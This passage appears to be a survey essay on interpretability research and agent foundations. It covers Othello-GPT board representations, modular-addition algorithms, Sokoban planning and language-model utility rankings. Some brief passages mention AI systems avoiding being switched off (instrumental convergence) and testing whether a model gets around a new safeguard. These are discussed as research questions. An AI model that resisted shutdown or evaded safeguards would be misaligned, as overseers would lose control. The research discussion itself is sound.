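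A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tried different labels on the same network. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). In their tests, the best layer gave these results:

| Probe | Labels | Squares correct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
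| With an extra layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The new labels, "mine" and "yours", suit the task because both players follow the same rule, which is to trap the opponent's pieces between their own. Describing the game in terms of black and white pieces requires two rules, one for each color, and a way to choose between them.

A little algebra shows why linear probes failed on the old labels. Suppose the network stores m, which is 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and t, which is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then m × t, where 1 means black. A linear probe computes αm + βt + γ and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive. A black disc is either mine on black's turn or yours on white's, so α + β + γ and −α − β + γ must both be positive. Their sum is 2γ, so γ > 0. A white disc is either mine on white's turn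 or yours on black's, so α − β + γ and −α + β + γ must both be negative, which gives γ < 0. No linear probe can satisfy all four conditions, but a probe with an extra layer can compute the product.

The 75% accuracy also makes sense. About 53% of squares are empty, and empty squares are easy to read linearly. A probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time.

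A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so both teams also changed the activations and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues counted 2.72 errors per position when they left the activations alone. Li's team had reduced the errors to 0.12 by searching step by step for activations that their more flexible probe would decode as a board with one disc flipped. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 by just adding the direction for "mine" or "yours". They also found that some attention heads attend only to every other move, and so to one player's moves, which supports the new labels without relying on a probe.

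Nanda and colleagues treat the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". It is a fair example of theory-laden observation, and it supports the milder version of the recognition claim, since careful researchers using the wrong categories reached a misleading conclusion about the form of the representation. It counts against the stronger version, because Li's team used those same categories and still found the board and could edit it. The better concept was also a familiar one, since Othello players already think about "my discs".

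Nanda and colleagues add that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on what the investigator chooses to measure. A neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects represents distance nonlinearly. But it is a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

Later work suggests that other networks also use the "mine and yours" code. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier studies as finding linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. *MetaOthello* (2026) found the same code in networks trained on Othello with altered rules, though the probes did somewhat worse on networks that had learned a mixture of games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used seven families of language model, including Llama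 2 and Qwen2.5, to retest the broader claim that such networks learn the board, and describes its evidence as more direct than that of the earlier studies.

### Adding with waves

Explaining the network that learned clock arithmetic required more specialised concepts. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. It began to answer the rest correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

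The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. Choose a whole number k and let w = 2πk/113. The method then has four steps:

1. Convert a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). With k = 1, these are the positions of a and b on a clock face with 113 hours.
2. Combine them to get the position of the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
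3. For every possible answer c, calculate the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
4. Repeat this for a few values of k, add up the scores, and choose the c with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, including zero. For 100 + 50 and c = 37, the difference a + b − c is 113, which makes the angle a whole number of turns for any k. The score is therefore largest when c equals a + b modulo 113.

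With only one circle, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. With k = 1, the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and 38 scores about −2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method as adding on several circles at once, each turning at a different frequency.

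The discovery began when Tom Lieberum, one of the researchers, observed that activations inside such a network rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. According to the first write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, this regularity was the reason for trying the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves. Because the transform works on every list, its working here proved nothing, but the number of waves the network needed was informative. If the network had no special connection with waves, the researchers would have expected all 56 frequencies to matter about equally. In the layer that first converts numbers into activations, only six frequencies were of any size, and later layers made significant use of only five.

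The researchers had to know about Fourier transforms to make this comparison, and the formulas in steps 2 and 3 to recognise that products of waves amounted to addition. Somebody without this mathematics could have noticed the regular rise and fall but would probably have struggled to say what it was for. But the researchers did not need to expect the answer. In a later review published with the first write-up, Nanda calls the algorithm "unexpected", although many undergraduate courses teach the mathematics.

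Nanda and colleagues then tested the explanation by removing frequencies from the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five made the network much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they kept only the parts built from those five, the network's error score fell by 70%. These results would have been very unlikely if the researchers had merely imposed a theory of waves on the network.

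Nanda and colleagues also measured how well earlier saved copies of the network would do with only the five frequencies. This score started to improve thousands of passes before the network got new sums right. The wave method had therefore grown gradually, which nobody could see from the network's answers. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers. The researchers could design this measurement only because they had already worked out how the finished network worked. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives the same account of the algorithm and notes that such measures typically come from first analysing the completed mechanism.

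### A second way to add

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks add differently. They called the method above "the Clock". It has to multiply terms that depend on a by terms that depend on b, which a transformer can do with its attention heads. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one ordinary and one with its attention fixed at a constant value. Both arranged the numbers in circles, so anyone who examined only the first layer might have concluded that both used the Clock.

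Two tests showed that the network with fixed attention was not using the Clock. In the Clock, a small change to the representation of *a* affects the score differently from the same change to *b*. In the network with fixed attention, the two effects were almost identical, with a similarity of 99%, compared with 33% in the ordinary network. The fixed-attention network's scores for correct answers also depended on the difference between *a* and *b*, which should have no effect under the Clock formula.

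To explain these results, Zhong and colleagues worked out a method that nobody had described before, the Pizza. It takes the point halfway between a and b, which lies inside the circle at

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, much like finding which slice of a pizza it lies in. It can do this with absolute values instead of multiplication. Absolute values are easy for a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The score for an answer c is approximately

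|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first explains why the difference between a and b matters and predicts where the method should fail. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The numbers 2 and 8 have the same midpoint but a different sum, so the method can't tell the two pairs apart. When the researchers left the network only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed at the predicted differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

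With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The 75% is worrying because someone who knew only the Clock formula could easily have called the formula a good explanation with some noise.

Zhong and colleagues' ordinary transformer did use the Clock, so they did not show that the original study was wrong about its network. They showed that which method a network learns depends on details of its design, since networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the researchers allowed attention to vary more. The concept of the Pizza also came from experiment, because the researchers invented it after noticing two results that didn't fit and looking for a method that produced both.

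These two methods cover only a minority of cases. By a strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) questions whether the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms, arguing that both approximate a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a whole number from 0 to 59 can be worked out from its remainders after division by 3, 4 and 5. Remainders of 1, 1 and 2, for instance, give 37. The method can't be applied exactly to 59, which is prime and has no smaller factors to use, but a wave with k = 15 repeats about every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers. A neuron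 that responds strongly to a therefore also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4, and gives something like a remainder after division by 4. Together, groups of neurons with different spacings identify the answer. The study found this pattern in a Pizza network and in a Clock network.

Both accounts could be right, because they describe the network in different amounts of detail. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) restates the earlier claim that Clock circuits multiply parts of the two representations, whereas Pizza circuits add them. This difference matters for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong, but not for explaining why several frequencies are better than one.

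### Shuffles, matrices and cosets

Addition modulo 113 is a *group*, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the set. One member changes nothing when combined with any other, each member has an inverse that undoes it, and (ab)c is always the same as a(bc). The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, in which ab means doing shuffle a and then shuffle b. Unlike in addition, changing the order can change the result.

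Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine members of various groups. They explained the networks in terms of *representations*. A representation replaces each member of a group with a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combination. For shuffles of five cards, each matrix can be a five-by-five grid with a 1 in row i and column j if the shuffle moves the card in place i to place j, and zeros elsewhere.

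According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network converts a and b to matrices, multiplies them, and compares the result with every possible answer c. For each c, it calculates the *trace* (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for "a, then b, then undo c". With the card grids, the trace counts how many cards end up where they began. The count is 5 if c is the right answer and at most 3 otherwise, because one card can't be out of place on its own.

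On a clock face, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score from the study of modular addition. The apparent trigonometric trick was therefore one case of a general method. Nanda took part in both studies. The general method required more advanced mathematics but no new results from networks trained on addition.

Chughtai and colleagues used only two representations to explain a network trained on five-card shuffles. One is essentially the card grid with a constant part removed. The other assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Together they explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When the researchers replaced the real scores with this approximation, the error score fell by 70%. The network's first layer used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, the same number that the two representations require.

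The random starting weights affected which representations a network learned and how many. The networks themselves differed, whereas with sparse autoencoders, different seeds gave different descriptions of one fixed network. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the general principle recurs, but that studying one network isn't enough to know what another contains.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) explained such networks with cosets, another idea from group theory. A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 shuffles that leave the first card where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed shuffle gives a *coset*. For example, the 24 shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 4 form a coset. If a belongs to this coset, and b moves the card in place 4 to place 2, then doing a and then b moves the card in place 1 to place 2. This reduces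 the 120 possible answers to 24. Similar facts about the cards in places 2, 3 and 4 leave only one answer.

The two accounts overlap a great deal for five cards, though they look very different. Each 1 in the card grid means that the shuffle belongs to a particular coset, so the trace counts how many of these cosets contain both c and the correct answer. The even shuffles also form a coset, as do the odd ones. A researcher who looked only at the scores could hardly tell whether the network was multiplying matrices or keeping track of cosets, and would have to study what individual neurons compute. In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested the two accounts and combined them.

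### When several explanations fit

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues argued that a single network can have many valid explanations. A network with two neurons shows how this can happen. Let the inputs x and y each be 0 or 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, x − y), h₂ = max(0, y − x), output = h₁ + h₂

One person could say that the network does logic: h₁ detects "x but not y", h₂ detects "y but not x", and the output means "one or the other". Another could say that it does arithmetic, calculating the distance between two numbers. Both explanations fit all four possible inputs. Setting both neurons to 1 gives an output of 2, which fits the arithmetic explanation better. But whether the disagreement has an answer depends partly on what people measure, because even this experiment can't separate the explanations if the network's users only care whether the output is above one half.

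A network can also use more than one method for the same task. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, from about the middle of an Othello game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that simpler circuits may be enough when few empty squares remain. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predicted moves almost as reliably as it did earlier, so the network apparently also uses that representation. An explanation that covers only one method may therefore be correct but incomplete.

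A worse problem arises when an explanation fits only because the researcher allowed it too much freedom. Li and colleagues point out that it is easy to write a program that works out an Othello board from a list of moves. A probe flexible enough to learn this program could read a perfect board from any activations that preserve the moves, even in a network with random weights. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg warn that a sufficiently flexible probe may compute or memorise a feature instead of extracting it. Li's probe with an extra layer got more than a quarter of the squares wrong on the random network, so it was not that powerful. Without this comparison, its 1.7% error rate on the trained network would have been much weaker evidence.

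The same trick works for whole algorithms. Suppose each of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113 produces a different set of activations. Somebody could make a table with 12,769 rows that translates each set into the angles of the Clock, and another that translates each set into the digits and carries of addition on paper. Both tables would be accurate, but neither would reveal how the network adds, because the table itself would supply the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues made this objection more generally in 2025, arguing that if researchers place no restrictions on how they map a network onto an algorithm, they can make any algorithm fit.

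Restricting the mapping, for example by allowing only linear probes, is the obvious remedy, but it can hide real structure. With the labels "black" and "white", it made a real representation of the board look barely present. When a strict test fails, a researcher has to decide whether the structure is missing, the test is too strict, or the concept is wrong. A better concept is most valuable in this situation. Li's team needed nonlinear probes to find the board, but linear probes were enough with the labels "mine" and "yours".

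*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds another safeguard by calculating what score is possible without the ability in question. For Othello, it measures how much of the real board can be predicted from a simplified one on which discs never change colour. Only accuracy above that level counts as evidence that the network keeps track of flips. In Li's network, a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was 98.6% accurate and covered 92% of the gap between the simplified board's score and the best possible score. The linear probe for black and white was 74.5% accurate, close to the original results. A more flexible probe for black and white reached 89.2%, well below the 98% that the earlier studies reported, so the best-supported conclusion is the one that uses the better concept, "mine" and "theirs".

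### What the cases give each side

These studies are good evidence that researchers need suitable concepts. In Othello-GPT, researchers missed a simple code because they used the wrong labels. The Clock formula fitted a network that used the Pizza algorithm, and the fit was close enough to mislead someone who had no alternative explanation. If "concept-first" meant only that researchers need concepts to interpret data, these studies would settle the debate in its favor.

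These cases give much less support to the claim that new theory should come before work on networks. The successful concepts mostly came from the rules of Othello and from existing mathematics, and none came from a general theory of agency or abstraction. Researchers usually chose a concept after they had seen something in the network, such as activations that rose and fell. The Pizza wasn't in any textbook, but researchers took only months to find it, and they had two puzzling measurements that it needed to explain. Experiments also decided between the candidates. Mathematics alone couldn't establish whether a particular network used the Clock or the Pizza, since both methods give correct sums.

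A defender of the concept-first view can reply that these cases were unusually favourable, because mathematicians had already developed Fourier analysis and group theory, and the researchers knew the right answer for every input. In his review of the modular addition work, published with *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says he picked a problem on which interpretability was unusually easy, and that real models are much more complicated. To explain some parts of a language model, researchers may need concepts that nobody has developed yet.

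The networks that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained would make a fairer test. They add correctly, anyone can train more of them, and neither the Clock nor the Pizza algorithm describes them. One group could try to derive the possible methods from mathematics, while another examined the lines and curves and intervened on them. Both groups would then predict which sums the networks get wrong after a particular kind of damage.

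## Whether a theory of agency must precede the search for goals and planning

Everyone agrees on what it means to add modulo 113, so researchers who studied the addition networks could check their explanations against known answers. Goals and plans are harder to study because people disagree about what a system has to do to have them. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot pursues goals of its own could first work out a theory of agency, or start looking with a rough definition.

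### Altair's case against experiments

Altair argues for theory in *Agent foundations*, which appeared in August 2025. When people ask which experiments he plans to run, he feels as though they had asked why he hasn't soldered up a prototype. His argument has four premises:

1. Agency does not depend on what an agent consists of, so nobody has to study one particular kind of agent to understand it.
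2. Researchers already have enough information about agents. They lack an understanding of that information.
3. The powerful agents that matter do not exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be too dangerous.
4. Current AI models do not show the phenomenon he wants to understand.

He therefore reads mathematics books, looks for the right definitions, and tries to prove theorems about them, as he thinks Alan Turing did for computation.

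The first premise gives no reason to avoid experiments. If agency is the same in any material, researchers can learn about it from any agent, including small ones that run on a laptop, just as a child can learn addition from marbles or a calculator.

Most of the argument depends on the second premise. Altair accepts that chemists needed experiments, because everyday observations fit many possible laws of matter. With AI, he says, people already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and of learning algorithms, and want to know what follows from them. He thinks several decades of life and many conversations with other researchers have given him enough experience to work from, though he doesn't claim he could have done this without any.

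But something can follow from known laws and still be very hard to work out by reasoning. The addition network's weights determined everything it did, yet its investigators still needed a pattern in the activations to get started. A commenter on the essay suggests that agents may be less like computation and more like complex systems, where theorists can prove a few neat results but have to simulate or observe the rest. Surprising measurements can also show theorists what to explain. The commenter's example is Kleiber's law, by which an animal 16 times as heavy as another uses only about 8 times as much energy. Biologists had measured this long before theorists derived it from the networks that supply the body, such as blood vessels.

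In the long comment on the essay, the critic mainly attacks the last two premises. The critic points out that we already have two kinds of test case in people, who are sometimes agentic, and current AI models, which are somewhat agentic and very cheap to experiment on. If a theory of agency doesn't help us understand either, the critic asks, why would anyone trust it about the first really powerful systems? People behave like agents in some respects and not in others, and the same is probably true of AI models. We don't yet know which respects these are, and the critic considers this empirical question perhaps the most important one the field could answer.

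Altair replies that by "experiments" he did not mean all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, but he has no theory yet, so there is nothing to check. He has worked on this for a little over three years and would not be surprised to need a few more. Another reader compares the field to string theory, whose objects no experiment can reach. Altair answers that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about "current and near-future systems".

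These answers are reasonable, but they change the argument. If current systems can test the finished theory, they must show enough of the phenomenon to count as evidence about it, so the fourth premise is at least overstated. The remaining claim is that looking at current systems now would not help him find the right definitions. He may well be right about his own work, since he knows what confuses him, and he does not extend the claim to interpretability research.

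### Systems that complete long tasks

AI systems have also changed since Altair wrote his essay. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in the same month as the essay. METR's estimate is about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

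These figures measure how long a task takes a person, not the model, and a system fails half the time on tasks of that length. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the 214 minutes is probably a little high.

Even so, the third premise now seems less of a barrier. A system that can do a day and a half of skilled work is a much better test case than one that can do an afternoon's, though the agents Altair worries about would be far more powerful than either. Researchers can now study a series of increasingly capable systems and see which properties grow.

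The figures provide much less evidence about the fourth premise, because finishing a long task is not the same as having a goal. One of the phenomena Altair has in mind is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means of achieving them, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. A system could finish a 12-hour programming job by following instructions one at a time and show no instrumental convergence. To find out whether a system shows it, researchers have to look for it directly, which requires some idea of what an agent is.

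### A thermostat, a chess program and a language model

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of agency, a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that taking the *intentional stance* towards it reliably predicts what it will do. Someone who takes this stance assumes that the system has certain beliefs and desires, works out what it would be rational for it to do, and predicts that it will do that.

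In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett addressed the worry that his account of belief makes beliefs mere useful fictions. He argued that a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. Suppose a chess program has 32 legal moves at each turn. Recording its choice takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. If an observer who assumes that it wants to win can always narrow the choice to two moves, recording it takes only 1 bit. Over a game of 40 moves, this saves 160 bits, before counting the few words needed to state the assumption. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which was right.

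The method works on a thermostat but saves no effort. One can predict that the heating will come on by assuming that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, or by knowing that it closes a switch below 20 degrees.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The paper draws causal diagrams in which one variable stands for how the system chooses and another for how its choices affect the outcome. Roughly, the system is an agent if changing the second variable would change the first. If a heater were replaced with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the device on when the room was cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the change, so the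 thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. The paper applies the same reasoning to networks trained by trial and error. Most would need retraining to cope with such a change, so the training process counts as an agent, but the finished network generally does not.

A chess program could choose its moves with or without looking ahead. If it looks ahead by consulting a list of legal moves, it will play differently as soon as somebody edits the list. A network that doesn't look ahead will keep playing ordinary chess until someone retrains it. The two could be equally strong under the usual rules, and then the intentional stance would work equally well on both.

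A language model will probably press a different button if its instructions say that the "delete" button now saves the file, but it will keep pressing "delete" if nothing in its input reveals the change. With language models, there is also some doubt about which system the question is about. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) questions whether the preferences researchers measure belong to a model itself or to a model in a particular setting.

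A reader of Altair's essay proposes another definition of an agent, as something that keeps its internal state within livable limits and can represent and pursue arbitrary goals.

| System | Does assuming beliefs and desires help to predict it? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Does it maintain itself and pursue arbitrary goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Hardly | Only through its designers | No |
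| Chess program | Yes | If it looks ahead using rules that people can edit | No |
| Language model | Often | If its input reveals the change | It can pursue many goals, but doesn't usually maintain itself |

Altair could reasonably take this disagreement as a sign that the concept needs work. But researchers can ask any of these questions without deciding which one defines "agent", and the choice depends on what they need to know. To find out whether a model will get around a new safeguard, they should ask the second question, which they can answer by adding the safeguard in a test environment and observing what the model does.

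### Finding a network's search and redirecting it

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) sets out a plan with three steps. Researchers would first find the network's internal concept for something people want the system to aim at, such as what its user intends. They would then find the process inside the network that searches for ways to reach a goal, and finally rewrite the network so that the search aims at the chosen concept. A way to tell whether a system is an agent is not enough for this plan, because the network must also contain both the concept and a search process that can be redirected toward it.

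This is attractive because it would remove one of the main problems in AI safety, that a network trained to pursue one goal may end up pursuing another. People would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth himself does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligent system, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

The plan assumes that the network has a usable concept of the target, as the idea of natural abstractions suggests it might, and that it contains a search whose goal can be swapped. In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth describes this search as one that takes in a goal or problem from a wide class, so anyone can redirect it by giving it a different one.

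A program that finds its way through a maze shows what he has in mind. A standard method, A*, always extends the route through the square n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach n and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. A simple estimate is the straight-line distance, which ignores the walls. If the program reaches square (2, 1) in 3 steps and the goal is at (5, 5), then h = √(3² + 4²) = 5 and f = 8. If somebody moves the goal to (10, 7), then h = √(8² + 6²) = 10 and f = 13. The new coordinates are all the program needs.

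A commenter objects that efficient systems are rarely like this. The chess program Stockfish also searches, but it judges positions in ways that are useful only for winning. To make it aim for as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, someone could keep the search but would have to replace those judgements and discard its tables of solved endgames. In the formula, the goal is in h as well as in the coordinates. Another commenter adds that no system can examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so most of the work is coming up with the few it does examine, and redirecting the final choice among them may not achieve much.

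Wentworth answers that general methods for producing estimates exist. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives a good estimate for any destination, so the method depends on the environment and not on the goal. The second commenter eventually agrees that a network could work this way, but still expects real systems to be more closely fitted to the tasks they were trained on.

The same commenter asks whether anyone could redirect an adult human in this way, given full access to the brain. Wentworth thinks so, although he says the result would be quite unlike a normal person. As evidence that people can take on nearly arbitrary goals, he describes an office worker who, over a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas, and moderate online debates.

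Critics of the plan doubt that this carries over to a permanent goal. A person's values may be spread across the whole mind, in habits, memories, emotional reactions and ideas about what kind of person to be. An employee finds the housing because of all of these, and drops the task if it starts to conflict with them. An edited goal might be dropped for the same reason. But a novelist can plot a convincing burglary without wanting to steal anything, which suggests that the ability to plan is fairly separate from the goals it normally serves. Neither example settles how a trained network would be organized.

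The first assumption may also be only partly true. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that a network might have only a very fuzzy concept for everything people care about. *The Plan − 2023 Version* adds that the people doing the redirecting would also need an accurate, ideally mathematical, representation of their own concepts.

Wentworth wants the theory first because he thinks the steps won't work reliably without it. But people can already investigate whether networks contain a search with a replaceable goal, and some have found part of an answer in a network that plays a puzzle game.

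### Plans in a network that pushes boxes

In the game Sokoban, a player must push each box on a grid onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a model of how moves change the board.

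Bush and colleagues first had to change the definition of planning. Earlier work on similar systems usually defined it as using an explicit model of the environment, which would have ruled out their network before anyone examined it. They instead required that the network form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does.

They also chose in advance two things that a planning network might represent about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. The network has 32 activations for each square in each layer, so a linear probe needed only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself, which is evidence that the network had computed these directions.

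To find out whether the network used this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for moving down the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time when the route was the player's and 80.6% when it was a box's. Adding random vectors of about the same size worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively.

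These experiments could have gone against the hypothesis. The probes might have done no better than probes that read the board, and the interventions might have failed. But a failure would have been harder to interpret than the success, because the network might still have been planning using concepts the researchers had not thought of.

The evidence for evaluation was weaker. It came mostly from pictures of the decoded plans, in which the network seemed to start on an obvious route, find it blocked, and switch to another. It also seemed to extend plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it is unlike the planning methods people usually build into such systems. Bush and colleagues had not chosen their probes to look for it.

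Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, using a separately trained network of the same design. They could read the plans without probes. The network's activations form 96 grids, or channels, each covering the board. In many of them, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will move from there in that channel's direction. The researchers counted 59 channels that held plans. When they erased what those channels had stored from the previous step, the proportion of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%.

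Because the plans were visible, Taufeeque and colleagues could read the algorithm from the weights. Some weights extend a path by one square in the direction of travel, so they contain part of a model of how moves work. (Theorists have also proved that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their environment.) Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path, erase its last few steps, and let an alternative replace it. This mechanism rejects bad plans, a requirement for which Bush and colleagues had mainly pictures as evidence. The researchers also tested a prediction that could easily have been wrong. They made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as large, and the network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, solved a 40 by 40 board.

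The researchers didn't need a finished theory of agency for this. They borrowed a definition of planning from neuroscience and computer science, loosened it, and refined their account as the results came in. But the search they found is much narrower than the one Wentworth hopes for. It builds plans starting from the targets in the picture, so someone could perhaps send a box elsewhere by writing in a different target, but there is no obvious way to give it a goal such as keeping the boxes apart.

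### Planning a rhyme

In Anthropic's study of rhyming, researchers started with the concept of planning but expected not to need it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a line that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used with a newer model. The researchers had expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to write the second line one word at a time and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

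Researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues started with the ordinary concept of planning, in which a planner settles on an end and arranges the earlier steps to reach it. The data could have shown that this concept did not fit in two ways. The model might have had no features for a planned last word at the line break, or changing those features might have altered only the last word and left a line that made no sense. Instead, the data refuted the researchers' own guess that the model did not plan ahead. This offers some reassurance to anyone who worries that researchers find only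 what they expect, although the researchers did already have the concept of planning.

It is less clear whether this counts as planning by the Sokoban definition. The model had two candidate words in advance, and they influenced the line, but the experiments don't show that it compared where each would lead. Researchers can agree about what happens when someone suppresses "rabbit" without agreeing on whether to call the behavior planning.

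### Whether a ranking of outcomes is a set of goals

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values instead of plans, using a much more developed concept, the *utility function* from decision theory. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that an agent prefers one outcome to another exactly when the first has the higher number. Such a function exists for any finite set of outcomes if the agent's preferences are complete (it can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C).

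They offered 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which the model would prefer. Models don't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each outcome's utility as varying around an average μ with a spread σ. The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns 0 into 50% and large positive numbers into nearly 100%. For example, let A have an average of 2 and a spread of 3, and let B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.3. The model should choose A over B 63% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 75% of the time.

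The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of triples would form cycles, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

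The data could have refuted the claim that the models' choices are coherent, and for small models they partly did. But coherence alone doesn't show that a model wants anything, since a printed list of hotel ratings is also complete and transitive. Mazeika and colleagues recognised that they needed evidence about decisions, so they also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. However, they were only stating a choice and did not have to act on it.

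Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether language models' preferences are even coherent. They asked seven models to make repeated comparisons, including whom to sacrifice to a runaway car. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. Their statistical test requires more than the absence of such cycles. If a model chooses A over B and B over C, each at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Nearly all combinations of model and task violated this condition by more than chance would explain.

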